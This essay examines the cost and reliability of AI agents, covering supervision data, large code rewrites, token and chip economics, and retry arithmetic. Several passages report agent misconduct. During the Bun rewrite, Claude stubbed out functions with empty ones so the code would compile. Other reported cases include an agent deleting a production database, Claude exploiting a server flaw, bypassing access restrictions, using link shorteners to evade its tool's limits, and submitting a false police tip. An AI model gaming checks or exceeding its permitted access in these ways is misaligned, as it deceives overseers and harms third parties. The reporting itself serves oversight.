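*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) describes similar trouble with evaluation, based on interviews with 19 developers of products that use language models. The developers had to assess product-specific qualities that were hard to define, with tight deadlines and few resources. The paper attributes their difficulties to the nature of language models rather than to poor practice.

The percentages from Pan and colleagues are not reliable estimates for all companies, because they recruited partly through their own professional networks and set out to study successful systems. The teams they interviewed used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, so firms may allow more steps today. But the focus on successful systems makes the step limits more striking, because these teams had the best reasons to trust their agents.

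### How long people leave a coding agent alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses usage data to show how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stretch was about 45 seconds, but the longest stretches were growing. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one stretch in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users had joined. The twenty-minute invoice job would have been close to the longest stretches that users allowed in autumn 2025.

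Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of about five hours, though it accepts that this is not directly comparable with the 45-minute figure from daily use. The comparison is weak evidence for an overhang, because an agent may do several hours of human work in 45 minutes, and users may be prudent to keep tasks well below the length at which the agent fails half the time.

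Two other findings support the idea better. The longest stretches grew smoothly, without jumping when a new model came out, which suggests that users' habits had been limiting their length. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless the user turns this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each action and started watching for trouble. This works only if they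 notice a bad action in time to stop it.

Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it, but the data can't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by its customers' agents, about half of them in software engineering. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If every action had the same 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of runs with 100 actions would contain at least one irreversible action. The true share is probably lower, because such actions are likely to be concentrated in certain jobs. Claude classified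 the actions, and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or simulated, or whether a person reviewed it later.

### What a year of runs costs

Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed were not very concerned about running costs. They described these as negligible compared with the pay of the doctors or senior engineers who would otherwise do the work, so they could justify using expensive models. Cost mattered more when the volume of work was high. One team adapted an open model to run on chips its company already owned, and another sent simple subtasks to smaller models.

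These agents mostly took few steps, however, and longer runs can raise spending quickly. In the introduction to a study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with the tool. At the costs worked out earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, a developer who starts five runs on each of 220 working days would spend about $6,800 a year if each run takes 100 steps and $18,000 if each takes 200. Those amounts are about 3% and 9% of the annual cost of an engineer at $120 an hour.

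Neither share is alarming, but for a firm with 1,000 developers the difference would be $11 million. The firm would struggle to predict the total, because as developers gain experience, they tend to give agents more freedom.

### Two programs rewritten in another language

The largest reported successes are rewrites of existing software. Bun is a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of the company's Claude Fable 5.

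GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent, moving it from TypeScript to Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) summarises the account by Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the work. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) adds that the project took 128 pull requests, which are batches of changes submitted for review.

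| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig to translate | Over 800,000 lines of new Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| AI use | About $165,000 at list prices | About $120,000 |
| Main supervisor's time | Most of the 11 days | About three weeks in total |
| Approach | Whole program at once | One component at a time, with 135 releases along the way |
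| Estimate without agents | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two |

The Bun project used 72 billion tokens of cached input, 5.9 billion of uncached input and 690 million of output. Cached input, which is text the model was rereading, made up 92% of the tokens. At Fable 5.2's rates, the same work would cost roughly $100,000 with caching and $650,000 without it.

Three engineers at $150 an hour would cost about $900,000 for a year, so the cost ratio was about 18%. That is well above the 3% median in the reply to Ord, partly because the Bun figure includes false starts and at least two AI reviewers for every change. Sumner estimated the human time himself, and his estimate may be too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because the original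 program keeps gaining features that the new one must copy.

Neither project clearly saved its company any wages. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to leave Bun in Zig and keep fixing its bugs. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, likewise says that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. Comparing the cost of the agents with wages therefore doesn't show what the companies saved, because they would otherwise have gone without the rewrites.

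GitHub's costs were also divided very differently from the invoice job's, where checking made up 92% of the cost of each attempt. Three weeks of an engineer's time at $150 an hour costs about $18,000, or 13% of the total, not counting the time of colleagues who helped. Toub can't have checked every line personally, since reading 800,000 lines in three working weeks would mean more than 6,000 lines an hour, so automated tests must have done much of the checking.

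### How agents could work for 11 days

For the 11-day Bun project, Sumner set up about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Each copy had a small job, such as translating a file or repairing a failed test, so most errors could be caught before later work depended on them. The project is good evidence that many short, checked runs can add up to a large result, but weak evidence that a single agent can stay accurate for days.

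Bun already had a test suite with about a million individual checks, and because its tests are in TypeScript, they worked on the Rust version without translation. The Rust compiler, which rejects faulty code, listed about 16,000 errors that the agents could divide among themselves. Once the full tests were running, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner confirmed that the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests.

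Preparation limited the damage from mistakes. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. They then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two other copies of Claude checked each change for faults. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, so they were less likely to repeat its mistakes.

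The work still needed an expert. Within about two minutes of the start of the full translation, agents sharing the same files began to undo one another's work, and Sumner had to restrict the commands they could use. Later, when the goal was to make the code compile, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty ones, which would have compiled but left the program unable to work. Sumner noticed and changed the reviewers' instructions to reject such workarounds. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". Few firms have someone who could run a project like it.

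The new version passed every test, but the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. In one, the translation put a necessary operation inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished programs, so the feature worked during development but broke for users. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents because the old program shows what the new one should do, although agents can miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. OpenAI also reports success with new software, where there is no old program to follow. It says three engineers directing its coding agent, Codex, started from an empty project and had about a million lines of code after five months. But the number of lines doesn't show how good the software is, and OpenAI has an interest in publicising the result because it sells Codex.

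The manufacturer could use its past reconciliations much like Bun's tests. The agent could redo all twelve of last year's monthly reconciliations, and the bookkeeper could compare the results with the versions the firm already trusts.

### Mistakes on real systems

An agent connected to a live system can do damage before anyone has a chance to correct its mistake. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of how developers supervise software agents, cites a July 2025 Fortune report that a coding tool from Replit wiped out a software company's database. A firm with a recent backup can recover from such a deletion, but it may lose whatever it recorded after that backup.

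In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action by Claude:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool.

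Some of the cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact".

Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The model had been assigned to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was on a police site about unsolved murders. In a separate incident, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

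Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the event. A user watching the agent closely might have stopped it, but nobody can interrupt an action they learn about months later. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

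### Why a good average may not be enough

A success rate counts all failures equally. Suppose one agent fails on 5% of reconciliations and each failure costs the firm $200 to fix, an average of $10 per run. A second agent fails on only 0.5%, but one in five of its failures destroys the ledger and costs $50,000, while the others cost $200 each. The second agent has the better success rate, yet its failures cost about $51 per run. For a small firm, the average understates the problem, because a single $50,000 loss could put it out of business before the savings from good runs add up.

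Testing can't easily rule out such failures. Willison quotes Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs from its cybersecurity tests, which found that six were involved in real incidents, or about one in 23,500. To be 95% confident that an agent's rate is lower than that, a tester would need about 70,000 runs without an incident. The incident rate comes from tests of hacking skills, so it doesn't apply to bookkeeping, but it illustrates how much volume matters. At that rate, a company making 1,000 runs a day would have an affected run about every three and a half weeks, while the manufacturer, with twelve runs a year, would expect one in roughly 2,000 years.

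A rare severe error rules out unattended use only if the agent has enough access to cause it. Several teams in the study by Pan and colleagues therefore restricted what their agents could access. One agent that investigates faults in live systems can read data and write a report but can't change anything. An engineer decides what to do. Such limits have to be built into the system, because an agent may ignore or work around a written instruction. Sumner came to the same view after some of Bun's tests overloaded the machine, and used the operating system to limit how much memory and processing power the tests could use.

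The manufacturer could give its agent a copy of the ledger, let it write only to a new spreadsheet, and block it from making payments. The agent could then run overnight without risk to the firm's records. The bookkeeper would still have to check the spreadsheet before anyone used it to pay a supplier, and enter any corrections in the real ledger by hand.

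## Whether better chips and cheaper electricity will lower the cost

Free computing would save the manufacturer only about $10 on each usable reconciliation, because most of the cost is paying the bookkeeper to check it. It would save far more on work that software can check, such as the Bun rewrite, where AI use cost about $165,000. How far such bills can fall depends on which costs make up the price of a token.

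### What the price of a token pays for

A provider's income from tokens has to cover chips and their memory, the network that connects them, buildings, electricity, staff, research and any profit. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a data center campus drawing one gigawatt (GW) costs about $41 billion to build, about two thirds of it for computing equipment.

To compare these one-off costs with a yearly electricity bill, we have to spread them over the life of the equipment. Epoch AI's model of a US data center sets the yearly cost at 24% of the purchase price for servers and networks and 13% for buildings. These rates cover both replacement and the cost of capital. The table applies them to Van Nieuwerburgh's figures. It also uses Epoch AI's electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and its assumption that the site draws 71% of its maximum power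 on average.

| Part of a 1 GW campus | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Racks of chips, including memory | $5.6 billion | 63% |
| Networking and other computing equipment | $1.1 billion | 12% |
| Buildings and cooling | $1.4 billion | 16% |
| Power infrastructure | $0.3 billion | 3% |
| Electricity | $0.5 billion | 6% |

These figures leave out maintenance, taxes and the site's staff, so the true shares are slightly lower. The cost depends much more on how long the chips last than on the price of power. Epoch AI estimates that a site with 1 GW of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year in total. That would rise to about $13 billion if the equipment lasted three years and fall to $7 billion if it lasted seven, a difference of about ten times the site's annual electricity bill.

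Computing is only part of what customers pay for. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is 55 cents per dollar of revenue. If electricity makes up 6% of that spending, about 3 cents of each dollar customers pay goes to power. The 45 cents not spent on computing and infrastructure cover salaries, other expenses and any profit.

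Serving customers probably costs much less than 55 cents per dollar of revenue. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* reports an 85% margin from the same filing. That margin must exclude most of the computing bill, presumably the part spent on developing new models.

### What cheaper electricity would save

The same calculation works for a single chip. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips draws about 142 kilowatts, according to Van Nieuwerburgh, or about 2 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and other overheads raise that by a fifth to 2.4 kilowatts, so an hour's electricity costs about 20 cents. In late November 2026, the implied rental price of a B300, the processor in those racks, was $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). So electricity was less than 2% of the rental price.

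Electricity makes up a larger share of the rental price for the older H100 because the chip rents for less. The H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rating by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling. That gives 1.75 kilowatts, which costs about 15 cents an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an October rental price of $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, so electricity was about 5% of the price.

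Halving the price of electricity would therefore save a renter 1% to 3%, and the owner in Epoch AI's model about 3.5%. On the $6.22 bill for a 100-step run, the largest of these savings would be about 22 cents.

Electricity is a larger share of the price for the cheapest models than for expensive ones. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token, or 1 to 17 cents of electricity per million tokens. That is less than half a percent of the $40 Anthropic charges per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, though the largest models may use more energy than this range covers. For Claude Haiku 5.5, which charges 50 cents per million, the top of the range would be a third of the price, but a small model is unlikely to use that much.

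These calculations may understate the cost of power. Huang (2026) writes in *Power grids can't keep pace with AI data center boom* that most cost models include the electricity a data center uses but not the power stations, transmission lines and grid works needed to supply it. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate includes some of this infrastructure, but together with electricity it makes up only 9% of the yearly cost.

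### When the power is not there

The price of electricity matters much less than whether a site can get any. In Epoch AI's model, a site costs about $7.9 billion a year before electricity, so if it is finished and full of chips but waits six months for a grid connection, its owner loses about $4 billion. That would pay for nearly seven years of electricity. Paying triple the normal price for power for three years would cost the owner less than the six-month wait.

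This explains why developers are building their own gas plants, which may be more expensive than the grid. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers, but most of it may be delayed or never built. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to be powering data centers by 2030. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the US projects. Gas turbines are scarce after orders rose by 70% in 2025. On-site plants also need 30% to 70% more capacity than the data center's demand to be reliable.

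Another bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, which the IEA expects to be in short supply until at least the end of 2027. *The Stated Policies Scenario* (IEA, November 2026) projected that data centers would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 485 they used in 2025. It named grid delays and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on growth.

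Estimates of demand differ widely. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects US data centers to need 521 to 843 terawatt-hours by 2030, with a central figure of 649, according to the advisory firm Stout. If that figure and the IEA's central figure were both right, the United States would use about two thirds of the world's data center electricity. The laboratory estimates what data centers could require, while the IEA allows for bottlenecks, so some of the gap may be demand that suppliers cannot meet.

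When providers cannot add chips quickly enough, they have to ration the ones they have. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic stopped covering use of OpenClaw, an outside agent tool, under its subscriptions and began charging for it by the token. An Anthropic manager explained that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns" of such tools. A shortage of power in Texas or Virginia can thus lead to a usage cap or a higher bill for someone running agents, even if the price of electricity hasn't changed.

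### Better chips at higher rents

Chips are improving quickly. An Epoch AI study of 500 AI supercomputers found that performance per chip grew 1.6-fold a year, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that computing per unit of energy rises about 40% a year.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* supports the second figure. In its data, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power capacity every ten. At those rates, computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and power capacity 2.3-fold, so computing per watt rises by about 43% a year.

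A better chip lowers the cost of a token only if its price rises more slowly than its output. At 1.6-fold growth a year, a chip three years newer should do about four times as much work. The B300 came out about three years after the H100 and costs about four times as much to rent. On this rough comparison, a customer who switches from the H100 to the B300 gets no more computing per dollar.

The two rental prices come from different months and different kinds of index, so the match could be partly coincidence. Newer chips can also work with less precise numbers, which suits language models and can raise tokens per hour by more than the general trend suggests. Even so, the comparison shows how a shortage can let chipmakers and the companies that rent out chips keep most of the gain from better hardware.

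Rents for existing chips have also risen. Nvidia said on its November 2026 earnings call that customers were renewing multi-year rentals of its older Hopper chips, which include the H100, at up to twice the original price. Rents for the B300 were more than 60% higher than at launch. These figures come from an automated summary of the call, DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026).

Nvidia also said that the cost of a token had fallen by nearly 60% since May. At Epoch AI's rate of chip improvement, six months would lower the cost by only about 21%, even if newer chips cost no more than older ones. The rest would have to come from better software, more efficient models or a favourable choice of comparison. The summary doesn't specify a model or test, and Nvidia benefits if customers believe that its expensive chips lower the cost of tokens.

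### The price of a fixed level of ability

Most of the fall in AI prices has come from getting the same results with smaller or better models. Epoch AI measured the fall by taking leading models' scores on six benchmarks over three years and tracking the lowest price per token at which any model could match each score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Epoch AI doubts that the fastest declines will last, because they all occurred in the final year of the data.

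However, price per token can mislead if the cheaper model needs more tokens to reach the same score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. It attributes a factor of about 3 per year to better algorithms, which leaves a factor of roughly 2 to 3 for cheaper hardware and competition between providers.

Token counts can also fall. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of work by Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve about 27% of a set of university-level mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2, at its low effort setting, got the same score with 5 million.

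Prices fall more slowly if we track a class of model instead of a fixed level of ability. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models into price tiers and found that prices halved every 1.10 years among economy models (a 47% annual decline) and every 1.55 years in the middle tier (36%). A buyer who always chooses a mid-priced model gets much of the benefit of progress as better answers and only some as a lower bill.

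### The price of the best model

The price of the best model has not fallen consistently. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it charged $5 per million tokens of new input and $30 per million tokens of output, the same as for the previous model (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). GPT-6.2 Astra now costs $8 and $40. But the price of cached input, which agents use heavily, has fallen from 50 cents to 40.

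The 100-step run priced earlier shows the combined effect. It would have cost about $8 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $15.79 with GPT-6 Astra, and it now costs $8.36 with GPT-6.2 Astra. After half a year of rapid progress, the price of a fixed number of steps with OpenAI's flagship ended up almost where it started.

A customer may still pay more, because newer models often do more work per task. *The Price of Progress* estimates that running the most advanced models on benchmarks becomes 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models are getting larger and reasoning for longer.

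Small models show how much prices depend on competition. On 30 July, five weeks after announcing GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI cut its price by 80%. That lowered the cost of the 100-step run from about $1.60 to 32 cents. Chip and electricity costs could not have fallen that much in five weeks. Woolf points to OpenAI's chart of quality against cost, on which Luna at its old price would have compared poorly with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Either OpenAI had been making a large profit on each token, or it decided to give up money to keep customers.

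### Whether providers sell below cost

If providers were selling tokens at a loss, today's prices would be a poor guide to future ones. Open models offer a way to check, because many companies can host them, and a host that did not develop the model has little reason to lose money on every sale. In *How much do tokens really cost?*, Wickham (2026) looked at what different hosts charge for Kimi K3, which Wickham considers close to the best closed models. Wickham thinks the suspicion that tokens are heavily subsidized is mostly wrong.

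The research firm SemiAnalysis ran long agent tasks on several subscription plans until it reached their weekly limits. A fully used $200 ChatGPT plan provided as much computing as $14,000 would buy at OpenAI's prices per token, according to TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026). The equivalent for Anthropic's $200 plan was about $8,000. The Chinese technology writer 科技刀哥 (2026), in *OpenAI和Anthropic的订阅模式正在暴露出尖锐的成本压力*, writes that OpenAI starts to lose money on its plan when a customer uses about 5.7% of the allowance, and Anthropic at about 10%.

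Those break-even points imply that SemiAnalysis assumed tokens cost about a quarter of their list price to serve. Both 5.7% of $14,000 and 10% of $8,000 come to about $800 of tokens at list prices, and the provider breaks even on that usage with a $200 fee. The two findings are therefore compatible, because providers can lose money on subscribers who run agents all day and still make a healthy margin on customers who pay by the token.

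Company accounts are harder to interpret because they mix the cost of serving customers with the cost of developing the next model. OpenAI lost $20.92 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $16.8 billion. OpenAI's loss does not show that it sold tokens below cost, but somebody eventually has to pay for the research. Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, about twelve times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. If demand is lower than expected, it will still owe that money, and it could either raise prices or cut them to use idle chips.

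### What a cheaper model gives up

Amazon released Ergo, a model whose weights anyone can download, on 1 December 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's internal coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. The table shows this and other results Amazon (2026) published for the two models.

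| Test | Ergo | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2 | 71.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | 70.0 | 69.5 |
| Amazon's coding test | 65.4 | 85.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 31.5 | 62.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 61.2 |
| Amazon's test of very long tasks | 20.5 | 60.1 |

The cheaper model matches the expensive one on two public tests but succeeds only about a third as often on Amazon's very long tasks. A buyer who looked only at the two public tests would greatly overestimate how well it does on long runs. Amazon wrote two of the tests in the table and sells access to Ergo, but it had no reason to understate its own product's score of 20.5.

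Ergo costs $1.41 per task on Amazon's coding test, so Opus 5.5 costs about $14. If checking were free and always correct, each success would cost $2.16 with Ergo and about $16.50 with Opus. Ergo's advantage shrinks when a person has to check every attempt, because Ergo needs more attempts per success. Under the earlier formula for the cost of a usable result, Opus becomes cheaper once each check costs more than about $40, or 20 minutes of an engineer's time at $120 an hour.

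On very long tasks, Opus becomes cheaper per usable result at a much lower checking cost, relative to the cost of computing. Suppose the tenfold difference in cost also holds there, and a run costs $10 with Ergo and $100 with Opus. Opus is then cheaper per usable result once a check costs more than $37, and $37 is unlikely to pay for a proper review of a task that long.

A small independent test found a smaller saving. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien gave Opus and Ergo a podcast transcript and asked for titles, verified links and a summary. Opus cost $1.04, while Ergo cost between 21 and 35 cents, or about a fifth to a third as much. Ergo's input price is a quarter of Opus's and its output price about a seventh, but it made more model calls and wrote 23% more tokens.

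Both models finished in about 3.7 minutes and chose the same title. Ergo found 20 verified links, while Opus found 32. Ergo also strayed from the requested format and included a personal topic about the guest without asking. It did better in one way, by opening a startup's website and noticing that its team was joining another company. Each model ran only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, a cheaper result may need more editing even when the agent completes the job.

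Ergo also shows how the price of a fixed ability falls, since what the best agents could do in the spring of 2026 now costs far less. Ergo beat GPT-5.5, a leading closed model of the previous generation, on both of Amazon's own tests, including the one with very long tasks, where GPT-5.5 scored 7.3. Ergo costs $1 for input and $3 for output, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5.

### Forecasts to 2030 and the interests behind them

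The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies and benefits from optimism about them, popularised the idea that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold a year. Its 2024 analysis described a price drop from $60 to 6 cents per million tokens over three years. Even a16z expected the decline to slow, because some of the methods behind it have limits. One such method, quantization, stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, and a model that has already gone from 16 bits per number to 4 can't repeat that saving many times.

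Gartner, which sells advice to corporate technology buyers, estimates that AI companies will need nearly $2 trillion a year in revenue by 2029 to justify their spending on data centers, Tangermann reports. Gartner calculated that with a 10% profit on each token, token use would have to grow 50,000- to 100,000-fold by 2030. Revenue can't grow nearly that much on the way to $2 trillion, so the calculation must assume that the average price of a token falls by something like a thousandfold. The calculation describes what would have to happen for investors to profit, rather than a forecast.

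The academic Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers to complete 183 GW of US data centers by 2032. Investment in these sites and others due later would average 3.6% of GDP a year. The new capacity could make chips much cheaper to rent if developers can get enough money, power and memory. The five largest spenders were on course to invest more than their operations brought in during 2026, so the plan depends on lenders. The IEA, which has no commercial stake in this market, finds that the energy used per AI task has dropped at least tenfold a year, but this mostly lowers spending on electricity, which is the smallest part of the bill.

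None of these sources forecasts the cost of an agent's run, so the estimates in the table below extend the measured trends to the end of 2030. They show what today's work might cost then, using the model that can do it most cheaply.

| Scenario | Assumption | Fraction of today's cost | 100-step run ($6.22 today) | Bun rewrite ($165,000 today) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Price of a fixed ability keeps falling 5-fold a year | 1/625 | 1 cent | $260 |
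| Middle | 3-fold a year from better algorithms, while higher rents cancel out better chips | 1/81 | 8 cents | $2,000 |
| High cost | Price halves every 1.55 years, as for mid-tier models | 1/6 | $1.04 | $28,000 |

The low-cost scenario uses the slow end of the 5- to 10-fold range because the fastest declines are the least likely to continue. The middle scenario seems the most plausible, since algorithms have kept improving while shortages have made chips more expensive to rent, but this is a judgment. Prices could stay flat or rise for a year or two while memory remains scarce. The trends come mostly from short benchmark questions, so costs may fall more slowly for long runs, where Ergo and other cheap models are still far behind.

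The choice of scenario makes almost no difference to the manufacturer, which mostly pays for checking, but it could determine whether a software company with a good test suite rewrites one program or all of them.

### Why spending may rise all the same

A lower price does not reduce a firm's bill if the firm's use grows enough to offset it. In the middle scenario, spending rises if use grows more than 81-fold by the end of 2030. The IEA notes that reasoning and agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query, so a firm that moves from chat to agents could pass that figure without hiring anyone or taking on new customers.

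*Photons = Tokens* argues that each tenfold drop in token prices expands the market more than tenfold. It compares falling prices to James Watt's steam engine, which used less coal for the same work and so made steam power worth using in many more places. According to the IEA, the major providers reported that active users tripled and revenue grew fivefold over a year in which a given ability became much cheaper. This fits the argument but doesn't prove that lower prices caused the growth, since better models and new products also attracted customers.

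Firms have already found their own use hard to predict. Uber spent its whole 2026 token budget in the first four months of the year, according to 许's Chinese report on AI pricing, *补贴→Token计费→降价！OpenAI打响价格战，Token经济学拐点将至？*. The report also cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, which show an average cost of about $13 per developer per working day, and less than $30 for 90% of users. The average comes to about $2,900 a year, well under the $6,800 calculated earlier for five 100-step runs a day. Many developers could therefore use agents much more heavily than they do now.

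Some of the extra spending will go on newer models instead of more tasks. A firm that could buy a model as capable as last year's for a fifth of the price may prefer to pay full price for one that fails less often, particularly if each failure takes up an hour of someone's time. It could also stay with the cheaper model and use the savings to try each task several times.

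## How much reliability extra computing can buy

A firm can spend its savings from cheaper computing on more attempts at each task, more thinking during each attempt, or more checking of the results. How much more reliable this makes the agent depends on why the agent fails and whether the firm has a good way to tell right results from wrong ones.

### Retrying the same task

Retrying helps only with tasks that an agent sometimes gets right. GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of METR's tasks near its 50% horizon. It always solved another third and never solved the rest.

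Suppose an agent always solves a third of its tasks, never solves another third, and has an independent 50% chance on each attempt at the rest. With one attempt per task, it succeeds 50% of the time overall. With up to three attempts and a perfect checker, it solves 87.5% of the last group (1 − 0.5³), which raises the overall rate to 62.5%. More attempts can't raise it above 67%, because the agent never solves a third of the tasks. If it had an independent 50% chance on each attempt at every task, three attempts would solve 87.5% of them.

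The extra attempts are also poor value. An agent that stops at its first success makes 1.92 attempts per task on average, because it uses all three attempts on every task it can't do. The additional 0.92 attempts yield 0.125 additional successes, or about one for every seven attempts. If the manufacturer's invoice jobs divided the same way, and each attempt cost $5 to run and $60 to check, each additional success would cost about $477, while the bookkeeper would do the job by hand for $240. If software could check the work for free, each additional success would cost $37.

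The 67% limit may be too low. An agent with a 10% chance of success on a task would fail all six of METR's runs 53% of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks may only be hard. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated attempts, found problems that a model solved in 1% of attempts or fewer. At a 1% success rate, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of including a right answer. But the system must then identify that answer among about 99 wrong ones, and choosing the most common answer is unlikely to work.

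### A checker that accepts some wrong results

Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, a the chance that the checker accepts a right result, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted results that are right is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)f).

The bookkeeper in the earlier example accepts every correct reconciliation and a tenth of the wrong ones, so if the agent succeeds 50% of the time, 91% of the accepted results are correct. Retrying until the bookkeeper accepts a result doesn't change that figure, because each new attempt has the same chance of producing a wrong result that the bookkeeper accepts.

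When tasks vary in difficulty, retries lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. The agent soon finishes the tasks it can do, so most later attempts go to tasks it can't do, where any answer the checker accepts is wrong. The table applies the same checker to METR's three groups.

| Attempts allowed | Right and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Nothing accepted | Share of accepted results that are wrong |
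|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 45% | 9% |
| 3 | 61% | 12% | 27% | 16% |
| 10 | 64% | 25% | 12% | 28% |
| No limit | 64% | 36% | 0% | 36% |

Going from three attempts to ten adds about three right results and 13 wrong ones per hundred tasks. A firm with an imperfect checker should therefore stop retrying early and give the remaining tasks to a person.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this effect in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They had models write many solutions to each problem, kept those that passed the usual tests, and then tested those much more thoroughly. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the first tests but failed the second. Some weak models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When the researchers also assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed the usual tests,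 the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. It could be zero if a wrong program did more harm than a right one did good. The models are old, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones.

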